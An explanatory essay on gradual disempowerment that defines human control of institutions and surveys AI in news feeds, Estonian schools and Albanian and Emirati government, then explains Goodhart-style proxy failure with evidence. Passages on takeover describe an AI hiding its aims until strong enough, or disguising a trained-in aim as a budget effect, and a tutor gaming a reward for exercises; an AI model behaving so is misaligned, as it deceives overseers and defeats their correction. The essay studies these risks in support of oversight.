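# Loss of human control over AI systems that jointly steer media, education and other public institutions

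## What does it mean for people to control an institution, and to lose control of it?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI systems replace them in its institutions. It concerns ordinary institutions such as newspapers, schools and welfare offices, and it does not require any AI system to seek power. Researchers disagree about how likely it is. Many also don't say what it would mean for a population to control an institution, and without a definition of control, nobody can test the claim that people are losing it.

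An imaginary country will serve as the example throughout. Most of its citizens get their news from one feed, owned by a private platform whose engineers tune it to increase the minutes people spend reading. Its state schools use an AI tutor, which the school authority judges by pupils' test scores. Its welfare ministry uses another AI system to decide benefit claims and judges it by cases closed per euro. The platform, the school authority and the ministry are the *operators*, the bodies that deploy a system and set its target. Each target is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, as test scores stand in for learning. The citizens might end up with a press, schools and a welfare office that they do not want, even though nobody is plotting anything and all the systems work as their operators intended. *Drift* is the growth of such a gap between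 the institutions citizens have and the ones they want, without anyone having chosen it.

### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or any of several states that they would accept. Under this definition, people do not control an outcome they want if it would have happened anyway, like tomorrow's sunrise, or if it came about by luck, like winning the lottery.

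Chin and colleagues define control by what people manage to get done, whether or not they can restrain the machine. In the AI literature they review, "loss of control" usually means that humans can no longer restrain a machine. The operators in the imaginary country could switch off every system tonight, but parents who want better schools would still have no means of getting them. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if a system merely disrupts what they depend on.

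Some social theorists argue that control over a society was always a fantasy, because outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. They recommend watching how the system works and shaping the conditions around it instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this already counts as control under their definition. In the same way, a shepherd with a good dog moves the flock without steering each sheep. The reply seems right, but a definition this broad has no precise boundary. They leave it to each context to settle what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean, so nobody could use the definition to identify the day on which a country lost control of its schools.

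It does yield four requirements, and these are more useful than the definition alone.

People must be able to set goals and change them. The citizens of the imaginary country do this by electing a parliament, which might decide that the welfare ministry should give disabled claimants more time. A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals at all, but with AI the more likely problem is that changing them is expensive. Chin and colleagues describe an organisation that pays heavily for a system built around one goal and then hesitates to change the goal, because it would have to replace the system. If the ministry has rebuilt its forms, staffing and budget around cases closed per euro, the finance minister would have to pay for a new computer system to give claimants the extra time parliament wants. The extreme case is *lock-in*, where nobody can reverse a bad arrangement, or reversing it would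 take sacrifices that nobody will make.

They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, then checking the result. A thermostat runs such a loop every few minutes. For voters the loop takes years and depends on other people. They learn about the schools from the news and from their own children, they vote, and eventually a minister changes the curriculum. Sensing can fail without anyone noticing. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that plans its routes with data from its timetable app and so overlooks elderly passengers, few of whom use the app. The benefits system can similarly overlook claimants who give up if it counts them as closed cases. Voters also rely on the news feed to learn about such problems, but a report about wrongly refused claims will reach them only if it keeps people reading, so a fault in the feed can hide a fault in the ministry.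 *Coupling* is the degree to which the output of one institution or AI system changes the behaviour of another. The feed and the ministry are coupled to a considerable degree, even though they have no direct technical connection.

The next requirement is capacity, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety in 1956. Whoever wants to keep something on course needs enough different responses to match the disturbances that will come. A boiler that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard because it lacks the power, or because its owner has capped the output to save fuel. For this reason, Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do. In the welfare ministry, the disturbance might be a recession, or a single claimant with irregular pay from several employers.

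In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for its human staff. Service on unusual cases then got worse, and the company started hiring people again. Its managers had wrongly assumed that an assistant that was fast on easy cases could handle the others too. Klarna was able to recruit again, but a ministry would find that much harder if it had stopped training caseworkers ten years earlier.

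Lastly, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery firm that pays drivers a bonus for every parcel scanned at the right address may find that a driver scans a parcel there and then keeps it. The parts' goals can also conflict with each other. Suppose the benefits system closes claims fastest by sending claimants back to school, while the school authority judges its tutor by average test scores. The schools then have a reason to turn away the people the ministry sends them. *Alignment* is how far a system does what the people it is meant to serve want, so the term has no meaning until those people are specified. The benefits system may do exactly what the ministry's accountants want but little of what its claimants want. Chin and colleagues add that tighter alignment often reduces capacity. If the ministry forbids every exception, the system will follow the rules but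 fail claimants whose circumstances the rules do not cover.

These requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, which could be classed as a lack of capacity. It could also be classed as a conflict between goals, because NASA chose to launch that morning under pressure to fly often, which was at odds with flying safely. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a failure than as a way to measure one.

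### Control on paper and control in practice

*Nominal control* is the formal right to decide, and *effective control* is the ability to change what happens by deciding. People can have the first with very little of the second. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler with a "Tank Day" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, under a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to the company's own investigation, a generative AI tool had supplied the slogan when someone asked it for a rhyme. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and none raised the date. The slogan itself was reportedly added later without any approval. If so, the reviewers had no chance to catch it, but they still had the right to stop the promotion, and it went ahead.

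The customers had more effect than the reviewers. They boycotted the company, and it fired its chief executive. A person who lives on benefits cannot boycott the ministry, and depends instead on *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

Boycotts, like votes, lawsuits and new laws, are a form of *explicit control*, the deliberate steering of an institution. People also have *implicit control*, the influence they have without trying to use it, because an institution needs their work, taxes, attention or cooperation. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) points out that societies have tended to serve human preferences partly because they could not run without human participation. Before the imaginary ministry automated its decisions, a minister who ordered staff to refuse every tenth claim would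 have faced slow work, leaks to the press and resignations. The caseworkers lost this influence when they lost their jobs, and nobody had to repeal a law to remove it because no law had granted it.

Control comes in degrees, and some particular person or group always holds it. A delivery firm can lose control of one lorry and still deliver the parcels. The ministry may have more control over its budget than ever while claimants have less say over their own lives. Chin and colleagues mention governments that use AI to increase their control over citizens as a case where one side's gain is the other's loss, but they deny that this is always so. If the ministry cannot explain its own system's refusals, parliament cannot get an answer, the claimant cannot appeal, and the minister is no better off than either of them. Anyone who says that "humans are losing control" therefore needs to specify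 which humans are losing control, and of what.

Whether people ought to have that control is a separate question. The system might well decide claims more accurately than the caseworkers did. But *legitimacy*, the rightful authority to decide for others, is distinct from deciding well. The ministry's decisions could become more accurate while citizens lost the power to choose what it should be accurate about.

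### How this differs from a takeover

Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI is about a more dramatic event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a "decisive" hypothesis in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a system far more intelligent than people, ends humanity or cripples it beyond recovery. In the usual story, an AI has aims of its own and conceals them until it is strong enough to act. *Gradual disempowerment*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that humans could lose power even if developers prevented all of this. The feed, the tutor and the benefits system have no concealed aims, so preventing AI from scheming would not solve the problem they pose.

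A seizure of power by a few people also differs from drift, which can happen without anyone wanting the result. A president might use AI to replace the officials and soldiers who would once have refused an order. That president would be getting the result they wanted, and so, on the definition above, would have gained control by taking it from everyone else.

Citizens may find it very hard to tell which of these is happening. In every case, elections can continue and ministries can keep publishing their decisions while votes have less and less effect. Suppose the benefits system begins to refuse far more claims from one region, and the ministry will not explain why. Remote claimants may cost more to process, so that the cost target works against them. But an official might be punishing the region for how it votes, or the system might have acquired an aim in training that nobody intended.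 The refusal letters would read the same in all three cases. Worse, an official or AI system concealing its aim would try to make the pattern look like an unintended effect of the budget.

The remedies differ, though. A court can remove a corrupt official, and engineers can withdraw a faulty model. But if the cost target is causing the refusals, replacing the official or the model won't stop them. Drift can also occur alongside the other dangers. An office that cut its caseworkers for efficiency, for example, has lost the people who might have disobeyed a would-be autocrat.

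### A short history of the idea

The fear that machines might end up in charge is old. Kasirzadeh finds it in the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and in Alan Turing in 1950, and she cites a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, against giving machines purposes that do not match human intentions. The idea that people could lose control without a villain is more recent. In "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how humanity might end up "going out with a whimper" as machines pursue what people can measure instead of what they want. The forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* starts from that phrase. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) observed that most technical papers had studied a single misaligned system, and they argued for analysing risks at many scales of organisation together.

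In January 2024, Kasirzadeh proposed the accumulative hypothesis as an alternative to the decisive one. In her account, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and the loss of trust weaken a society's resilience until a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse permanently. Much of the later work differs on this last point, since an institution can drift away from its citizens for decades without collapsing. Kulveit and his coauthors developed the best-known version of the idea in 2025, arguing that institutions stayed responsive to people because they needed them, and that AI removes this need. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, applied their thesis to the individual mind. He expects a "slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy", in which people who rely on AI lose skills such as critical thinking and decision-making. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social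 singularity?*, treats these authors as one school and criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

By the autumn of 2026 the idea had reached general news. In September Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed humanity's loss of control over society as one of the things people mean by "doom". CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* appeared on 19 October, and Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026) retold it on the technology site Futurism a day later. Landymore credits Kulveit's paper with coining the term, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had published Eisenpress's *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (2024) about a year before Kulveit's paper.

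## How much do AI systems already decide in media, schools and government?

No real country has handed its news, schools and welfare office over to AI the way the imaginary one has. Ranking software already selects much of what people see online. But AI tutors are newer and mostly optional, and governments have announced far more AI systems than they have put into use.

One way to compare such different systems is by what happens if no person steps in. A system *advises* if its output has no effect until a person makes a decision. It *decides subject to review* if it makes the decision but a person must confirm or can overturn it. It *acts alone* if its output takes effect without anyone looking at the individual case. These labels describe only nominal control, so a system has more influence than its label suggests if a caseworker accepts all its recommendations.

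### News feeds and chatbots

Software decides what appears in social media news feeds on a very large scale. When someone opens an app, the software chooses which posts to show and in what order, and no editor reviews the selection. Moderators may remove a post later, and engineers may adjust the software.

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) gives an idea of the feed's reach, averaged over 48 markets. For the first time, more respondents got online news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51%). Some 77% watched news videos online each week, and all the growth in that habit was on platforms that news organisations do not own.

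These percentages are of people, not news. Someone who reads a newspaper's website for an hour and then sees two headlines on a social network counts in both groups. Some social network users mainly see posts from accounts they chose to follow. The 54% therefore doesn't mean that algorithms select 54% of the news, and the true share would be hard to determine.

Chatbots decide more than feeds do, because they write the answer as well as choose the material. According to the Reuters Institute, 10% of people use them for news, up from 7% a year earlier. Among people under 35, the figure is 16%. Use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany, so it isn't safe to assume a steady worldwide rise.

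Platforms rarely publish what their rankers aim at. Twitter, now called X, is an exception. The code it released in 2023 estimated how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it, repost it or report it. It then multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

X's earlier ranking algorithm scored posts by a weighted sum of the user's predicted reactions. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and a report had negative weight. In the version X published in January 2026, a neural network adapted from the Grok language model makes the predictions. X also dropped most of its engineers' hand-written rules, which leaves fewer places where a person's judgement enters the ranking. The score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions. The new version may predict those reactions better, but neither version has a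 term for whether the user ends up well informed.

### AI in schools

Estonia publishes detailed figures on its national programme AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian). Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching* names the president's digital advisory board, the education ministry and the founders of Skype and Wise as the programme's initiators. Private donors and the ministry each pay half. The programme trains teachers and gives upper secondary pupils an app that OpenAI built with researchers at the University of Tartu. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, pupils received access in late January 2026, after a change in the law in December 2025.

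An AI app used in Estonian schools gives advice, while teachers remain responsible for lessons and marks. The app's designers made it withhold direct answers, even to a simple question about the chemical properties of metals, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

By May, 154 of 156 schools had joined the programme, but most pupils did not use its app regularly, according to slides by the programme's managing director, Ivo Visak (TI-Hüpe, 2026). The foundation that runs the programme had invited 19,674 pupils to use the app, and 12,417 had opened an account, short of the 80% target. Only 5,705 used it in a month, which is 46% of account holders, against a target of 60%, and 29% of those invited. In a survey of 182 pupils, average satisfaction was 3.07, against a target of 4.2. Some complained that the app asks too many questions, and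 some preferred ordinary ChatGPT.

That last complaint makes the low figures harder to interpret. A pupil who ignores the official app may be doing homework with a commercial chatbot that the school does not control. AI is also changing schools without making decisions in them. In a TI-Hüpe survey in spring 2026, 71% of responding teachers said they had changed their homework tasks because of AI, up from 66% the previous autumn, and 31% said they had changed how they assess pupils.

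The targets in the slides cover schools, accounts, monthly users and satisfaction, but not learning. The programme is relying on a study of more than 9,000 pupils by the University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI to measure that, with results due in the 2027/28 school year. OpenAI, a supplier of the app, is therefore helping to evaluate it, although Tartu leads the study. Meanwhile, the programme is expanding. Its plan for 2026/27 covers 38,000 pupils in new tenth grades and vocational schools, along with tools and training for up to 15,000 teachers of younger children. The foundation also plans to make the app's behaviour "more flexible". If that means more direct answers, satisfaction would probably rise, but pupils might learn less.

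The Estonians running the programme know that they depend on foreign companies. Early negotiations included OpenAI and Anthropic, and the programme now uses models from OpenAI and Google. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak argues that if Estonia does not steer the use of AI in schools, private companies will. He told the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation, that the way a model talks about politics and values comes from the people who built it.

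The foundation also commissioned a risk analysis from ethicists at the University of Tartu, which AI Leap summarises on its website. One of its twelve risks is "value drift", where an app controlled by an outside company might convey values at odds with those of the Estonian state. The supplier might also raise its prices, and schools might have too little control over the app to meet their legal duties. A home-grown replacement, however, might be worse and less secure. The analysts recommend judging the app by the goals of Estonian education.

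In December 2025 El Salvador agreed with xAI to bring its Grok model to more than a million pupils over two years. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, but five months later its parliament downgraded them from official textbooks to optional teaching material. South Korea's reversal shows that a legislature can still undo a national AI programme, at least while it is new.

### An AI minister and an AI that drafts laws

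In the autumn of 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would eventually handle all decisions on government purchasing, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* reports that he promised procurement "100 percent free of corruption".

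Diella, Albania's virtual minister, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's online services portal, and more than a year later it was technically still one. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, cites an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. The legal scholar Sokol Hazizaj told the German broadcaster DW that the title of minister has no basis in the constitution, because a minister must be a person who answers to citizens.

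The government's plans are more modest than its announcement. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a page from the government's Media and Information Agency that was online in November 2026, Rama says work on a new electronic purchasing system is about to start. Diella would oversee the technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the examination of bids, and people would make the decisions. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, online in September, gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

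Even the future Diella would formally only advise, but it would help write the specifications, which often determine who can win a contract. The official who signs the award would be choosing among bids that Diella had also helped assess. It also matters who builds such a system. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed this anti-corruption system of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks.

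Some of Albania's less famous AI projects come closer to lawmaking. The country uses AI to translate its laws and align them with those of the European Union, according to *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026). The government also planned to give each of 83 members of parliament an AI assistant by the end of 2026. McCarthy Tétrault says the assistants would transcribe sessions, summarise what members had missed and suggest responses in debates.

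The United Arab Emirates drew similar headlines in 2025 with a plan to use AI to help write its laws. The system was still in development in November 2026. In Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the secretary-general of the cabinet, Maryam Al Hammadi, says the government hopes to release it to public bodies and legal specialists in 2027. It would look for gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. The target is to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Al Hammadi also argues that laws should be judged by their effect on people's quality of life, but she gives no figure for this.

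More broadly, the Emirati government wants a 50% shift within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out every step of a task without a person directing each one. Al Hammadi gives the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence. She adds that the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and to challenge a wrong or biased decision. Such an agent could well act alone in ordinary cases, with a person becoming involved only after a complaint.

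A new decree-law seems to rule that out. *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (The National, 2026) reports that humans must review AI-generated decisions and recommendations, and that AI may not take over the decision-making powers of government authorities. It isn't obvious how this fits with the 50% target. Reading every case will use up much of the time saved, but if officials read only a sample, most decisions will take effect without anyone having looked at them. The AI adviser that the cabinet gained in September 2026 doesn't raise this problem, because its role is advisory (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

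### Tax, benefits and policing

Systems that get no press coverage can have more power than an AI minister. Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine, unless something about the return calls for an official's attention. The software applies written rules and risk filters and does not need a language model. Britain's welfare department has used machine learning to flag requests for benefit advances that might be fraudulent, with staff making the decision. London's police use live facial recognition software that reports possible matches, and an officer decides whether to stop the person.

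In these cases the authorities let the more predictable software act alone and kept a person between the less predictable kind and the public. This division is sensible but doesn't guarantee safety, since simple software has also done serious harm in benefits offices. It also may not last, because a ministry that trusts a newer model as much as its tax software could let that model act alone too.

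### How far the systems are connected

AI systems would jointly steer a country's institutions only if they affected one another or pushed in the same direction, so a single system in one office would not count, however powerful. The published accounts of the Estonian, Albanian and Emirati programmes describe no case of AI systems in different institutions coordinating with each other, and none in which a media feed, an AI tutor and a government system together changed policy.

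Some of these systems share a supplier. GovInsider reports that Albania's state agency built Diella on Microsoft's models and on OpenAI's, which it used through Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI also helped build the Estonian school app, and people can ask its chatbot, ChatGPT, for news. One company's models have reached all three fields, but in different countries and for different jobs. Sharing a supplier is weaker than coupling, because what a pupil types in Tallinn doesn't change Diella's answers to a citizen in Tirana. However, a flaw in a shared model could still appear in both places at once. Two examples cannot show how common such overlaps are.

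Estonia has taken some precautions. It uses two suppliers, and its national language institute has begun testing language models for safety, command of Estonian and knowledge of Estonian culture. Without such tests, a ministry might not notice that an update had changed how its AI tutor describes history.

Shared data could create closer links. Albania's plan would give Diella access to more than 40 public registers, so that businesses no longer have to collect documents for a bid. According to Al Bayan, the Emirati law-drafting system would connect laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, propose changes, and then track how authorities enforce the laws and what effects they have. One system would supply most of the information for both making a law and checking it afterwards. The specialists who review its drafts would have the right to reject them. But if the system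 misjudged how an existing law was working, its proposal for a new one would probably repeat the mistake, and the specialists would need another source of information to notice.

That system is still a plan, and most of the others described here either only advise or have a person responsible for the decision, with the feed as the large exception. The worry about joint steering is therefore mainly about where the trend leads, and the trend is uneven. More people ask chatbots for news each year, and the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to take on a large part of government work by about 2028. Yet most Estonian pupils invited to use the official app do not use it in a typical month, and Albania's AI minister is not yet handling procurement.

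## Why can pursuing a measurable target lead an institution away from its purpose?

X ranks posts by the reactions it predicts, and Estonia's school programme has targets for accounts and monthly users. These are sensible things to count because a computer can tally them every day for almost nothing. Nobody can measure how informed the public is or how educated a child is that easily, so operators use a proxy. At first it usually works, because schools where pupils learn a lot tend to have good test scores. But the scores become a worse guide to learning when someone pushes hard to raise them.

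In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity is likely to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. In its later, better-known form, *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view of social statistics in the same decade. According to *Campbell's law*, the more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. Campbell had in mind people with something to gain, whereas the regularities Goodhart described can break down even if everyone is honest.

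### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that usually go under Goodhart's name.

The mildest form of this problem is *regressional* failure. Suppose a school authority picks the ten schools with this year's best scores so that others can copy their methods. Scores reflect luck as well as good teaching, so the ten will include some schools that merely had a lucky year. Their teaching is probably still better than average, but not as good as their scores suggest. Every inexact proxy has this flaw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that pushing harder on a proxy can do harm if very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are common enough. Otherwise, it may simply stop helping.

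In *extremal* failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among people who read the news for ten to forty minutes a day, those who read longer may well be better informed. But someone whose feed keeps them on it for six hours a day is probably scrolling compulsively. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this kind of failure as especially worrying because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Data from ordinary readers would not help an engineer predict the change.

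*Causal* failure occurs when the intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test technique. Marks go up, but a pupil's result on one test becomes a weaker guide to how they would do on another. A teacher who alters the marks after the test breaks the link completely.

*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Similarly, when a reply counted for 27 times as much as a like in X's ranking, anyone who wanted a large audience had a reason to write posts that people would argue with.

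These failures often occur together. A welfare ministry with entirely honest staff would avoid most adversarial failures but still face the others.

### Forty hours in a school

A small calculation shows how a target can help at first and do damage later. A school has 40 teaching hours a week. It divides them between skills that the official test covers, such as arithmetic, and skills that it does not, such as holding a discussion. Both have diminishing returns, so the first hour spent on a skill teaches more than the twentieth. Square roots are a simple way to write this:

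true value = √(tested hours) + √(untested hours)

proxy = √(tested hours)

| Tested hours | Untested hours | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3.16 | 8.64 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.48 | 8.64 |
| 35 | 5 | 5.92 | 8.15 |
| 40 | 0 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

The school starts with 10 tested hours, and the authority begins to reward test scores, the proxy. When the school moves to 20 hours, the proxy rises by 41% and true value rises from 8.64 to 8.94, so the reward is a good idea up to this point. If the school then moves to 40 hours, the proxy rises by another 41%, but true value falls by 29%.

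The authority cannot tell the second move from the first by looking at test scores. A careful authority might even have commissioned a study after the first move to check whether pupils at schools with rising scores were really better educated. It would have learned that they were, and continued with more confidence.

The damage also comes late. At 30 tested hours the pupils are exactly as well off as they were at the start, while the proxy is 73% higher. About 70% of the total loss occurs in the last five hours, when the school cuts the little discussion it has left and the authority has already seen years of good results.

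### Targets that leave something out

The school example has only two skills and a made-up formula, so it doesn't prove anything about institutions in general. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a much broader result. In its model, a machine keeps changing the world until its target is as high as possible. The person who sets the target cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are scarce.

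If the process reaches a stable state, every attribute missing from the target ends at its lowest possible value. As long as any of a missing attribute remains, the machine can score higher on the target by taking resources away from that attribute. For example, it could abolish class discussions simply because they use hours that could go to arithmetic.

This might not matter much if nobody cared about discussions, so the main theorem adds two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish. Second, at least one attribute missing from the target must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. When both conditions hold, the machine eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level, however low. Choosing a different incomplete target or a different method of optimisation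 does not prevent this.

In one illustration, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They have to trade these off because users' attention is limited. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. When the recommender optimises revenue and quality of engagement, overall value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, so even a platform that could measure well-being would fail if it optimised only well-being and one other attribute.

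In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts that attributes left out of the target fall to their minimum, but finds the main theorem less alarming than it looks. Teaching hours cannot go below zero, so the school loses 29% of its value and no more. If the starting point is bad enough, maximising one attribute can even be an improvement. In one of Neth's examples, a world that wastes much of its capacity has two units of happiness and two of beauty. A machine that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, a slightly higher total.

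Neth also points out that the theorem excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly fail on such a scale. He proposes a different condition. Full optimisation of a proxy must eventually do harm if the institution currently provides some of a good that the proxy omits, and if losing all of that good would leave things worse than today no matter what else improved. The school meets this condition, since no timetable without untested skills is worth more than 6.32. A welfare ministry probably meets it too, since few citizens would accept a benefits office that never listened to a claimant, however cheaply it closed cases. But neither theorem shows when the harm would begin, and an institution might stop long before it reaches the extreme.

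A target can also go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a machine earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the target also gives a small reward for being at an intermediate step, the best policy under that target is to stay there forever. Similarly, an AI tutor given a small reward for completed exercises could keep a pupil on exercises she has already mastered.

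### Changing the target in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can avoid the harm by revising the target. At each review, the person includes in the target the attributes where an extra unit of resources adds the most value. Up to a point, every rise in the new target is also a rise in true value, and the person must revise the target again before the machine passes that point. With 10 tested hours, one more is worth more than the untested hour it replaces, so the school authority is right to reward test scores. It should stop rewarding them at 20 tested hours, when the two are worth the same.

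Suppose the school moves another five hours of its timetable to tested skills each year. An authority that reviews its target after two years will stop the shift when the timetable is at its best. If it waits five years, it will find 35 hours spent on tested skills and a school worse than the one it set out to improve. A machine that changes things faster needs more frequent reviews, so a ministry that replaces slow caseworkers with fast software but keeps its five-year review weakens its own control.

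The proof also requires that the machine does not destroy one good thing without gaining another, and that people remain able to change its target. Without the first assumption, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

Neth objects that this remedy requires the person to know how much every attribute matters at every moment, including those that nobody can measure. Someone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and looking for a better proxy, which requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. This is sensible advice for a ministry, but it would be hard to follow. In the school example, true value falls by less than 1% between 20 and 25 tested hours, and no parent or inspector would notice that.

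Another protection is to prevent the AI system from changing anything its target doesn't measure. For example, a school authority can guarantee two hours of music a week regardless of test scores. But the authority must first identify music as something to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the list of such things to be long and partly unknown.

### Evidence from schools and hospitals

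In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils who failed standardised tests and putting low-scoring schools on probation. The economist Brian Jacob, in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), compared the results with earlier trends in the city and with other large Midwestern districts. Mathematics and reading scores rose sharply on the test used for these decisions, but younger pupils did no better on a state exam that carried no consequences. Teachers also shifted effort away from science and social studies, much as the school with forty hours would.

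Some teachers cheated. For *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's test records for suspicious patterns of answers and unexpected jumps in scores. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

That is strong evidence for Campbell's law, but other evidence suggests that judging schools by test scores can also improve learning. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required annual testing throughout the United States. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Jacob compared states that already judged schools by test scores with states that had to start, using results from a separate national test that had no consequences for schools. Fourth-graders' mathematics scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil from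 the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Their reading did not improve. The law seems to have helped children learn some real mathematics, whatever its effect on untested subjects.

In the 2000s the government set limits on waiting times in English hospitals, with similarly mixed results. Managers who missed the targets risked their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe an eye department that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years, and probably more.

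In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied a target that required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. They looked at the cluster of patients who left just before the limit and estimated how long those patients would have waited without the target. The target shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions by leading doctors to admit more people to hospital wards. Yet mortality among the affected patients fell by 14%, and the evidence suggested that the shorter waits were the reason.

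In an emergency, delay is dangerous, so the proxy was close to the goal. At the eye department, the target often did not cover the patients who most needed a prompt appointment. This difference fits the theory quite well. A target does the most good where an institution has been neglecting what the target measures, and the most harm where other vital work needs the same staff.

### Evidence from news feeds

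People wrote the timetables and cancelled the appointments in Chicago and England, but software ranks a news feed, and it can adjust to its target far more often than a headteacher can. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether the ranking on Twitter, now X, gave users what they said they wanted.

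In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the engagement ranking selected for each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, which the user would have seen without the ranking. Users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

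The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the proxy, time spent on the platform, yet users wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

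For tweets of all kinds, however, users slightly preferred the ranked selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. Someone who mainly wants football and jokes may be better off with the ranking. The failure concerns political content, so this overall preference offers little reassurance to anyone who hopes voters will use the feed to monitor their government.

The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It may also understate the effect of the ranking. If people had already learned to write what the ranking promotes, the recent tweets used for comparison were angrier than they would have been without it.

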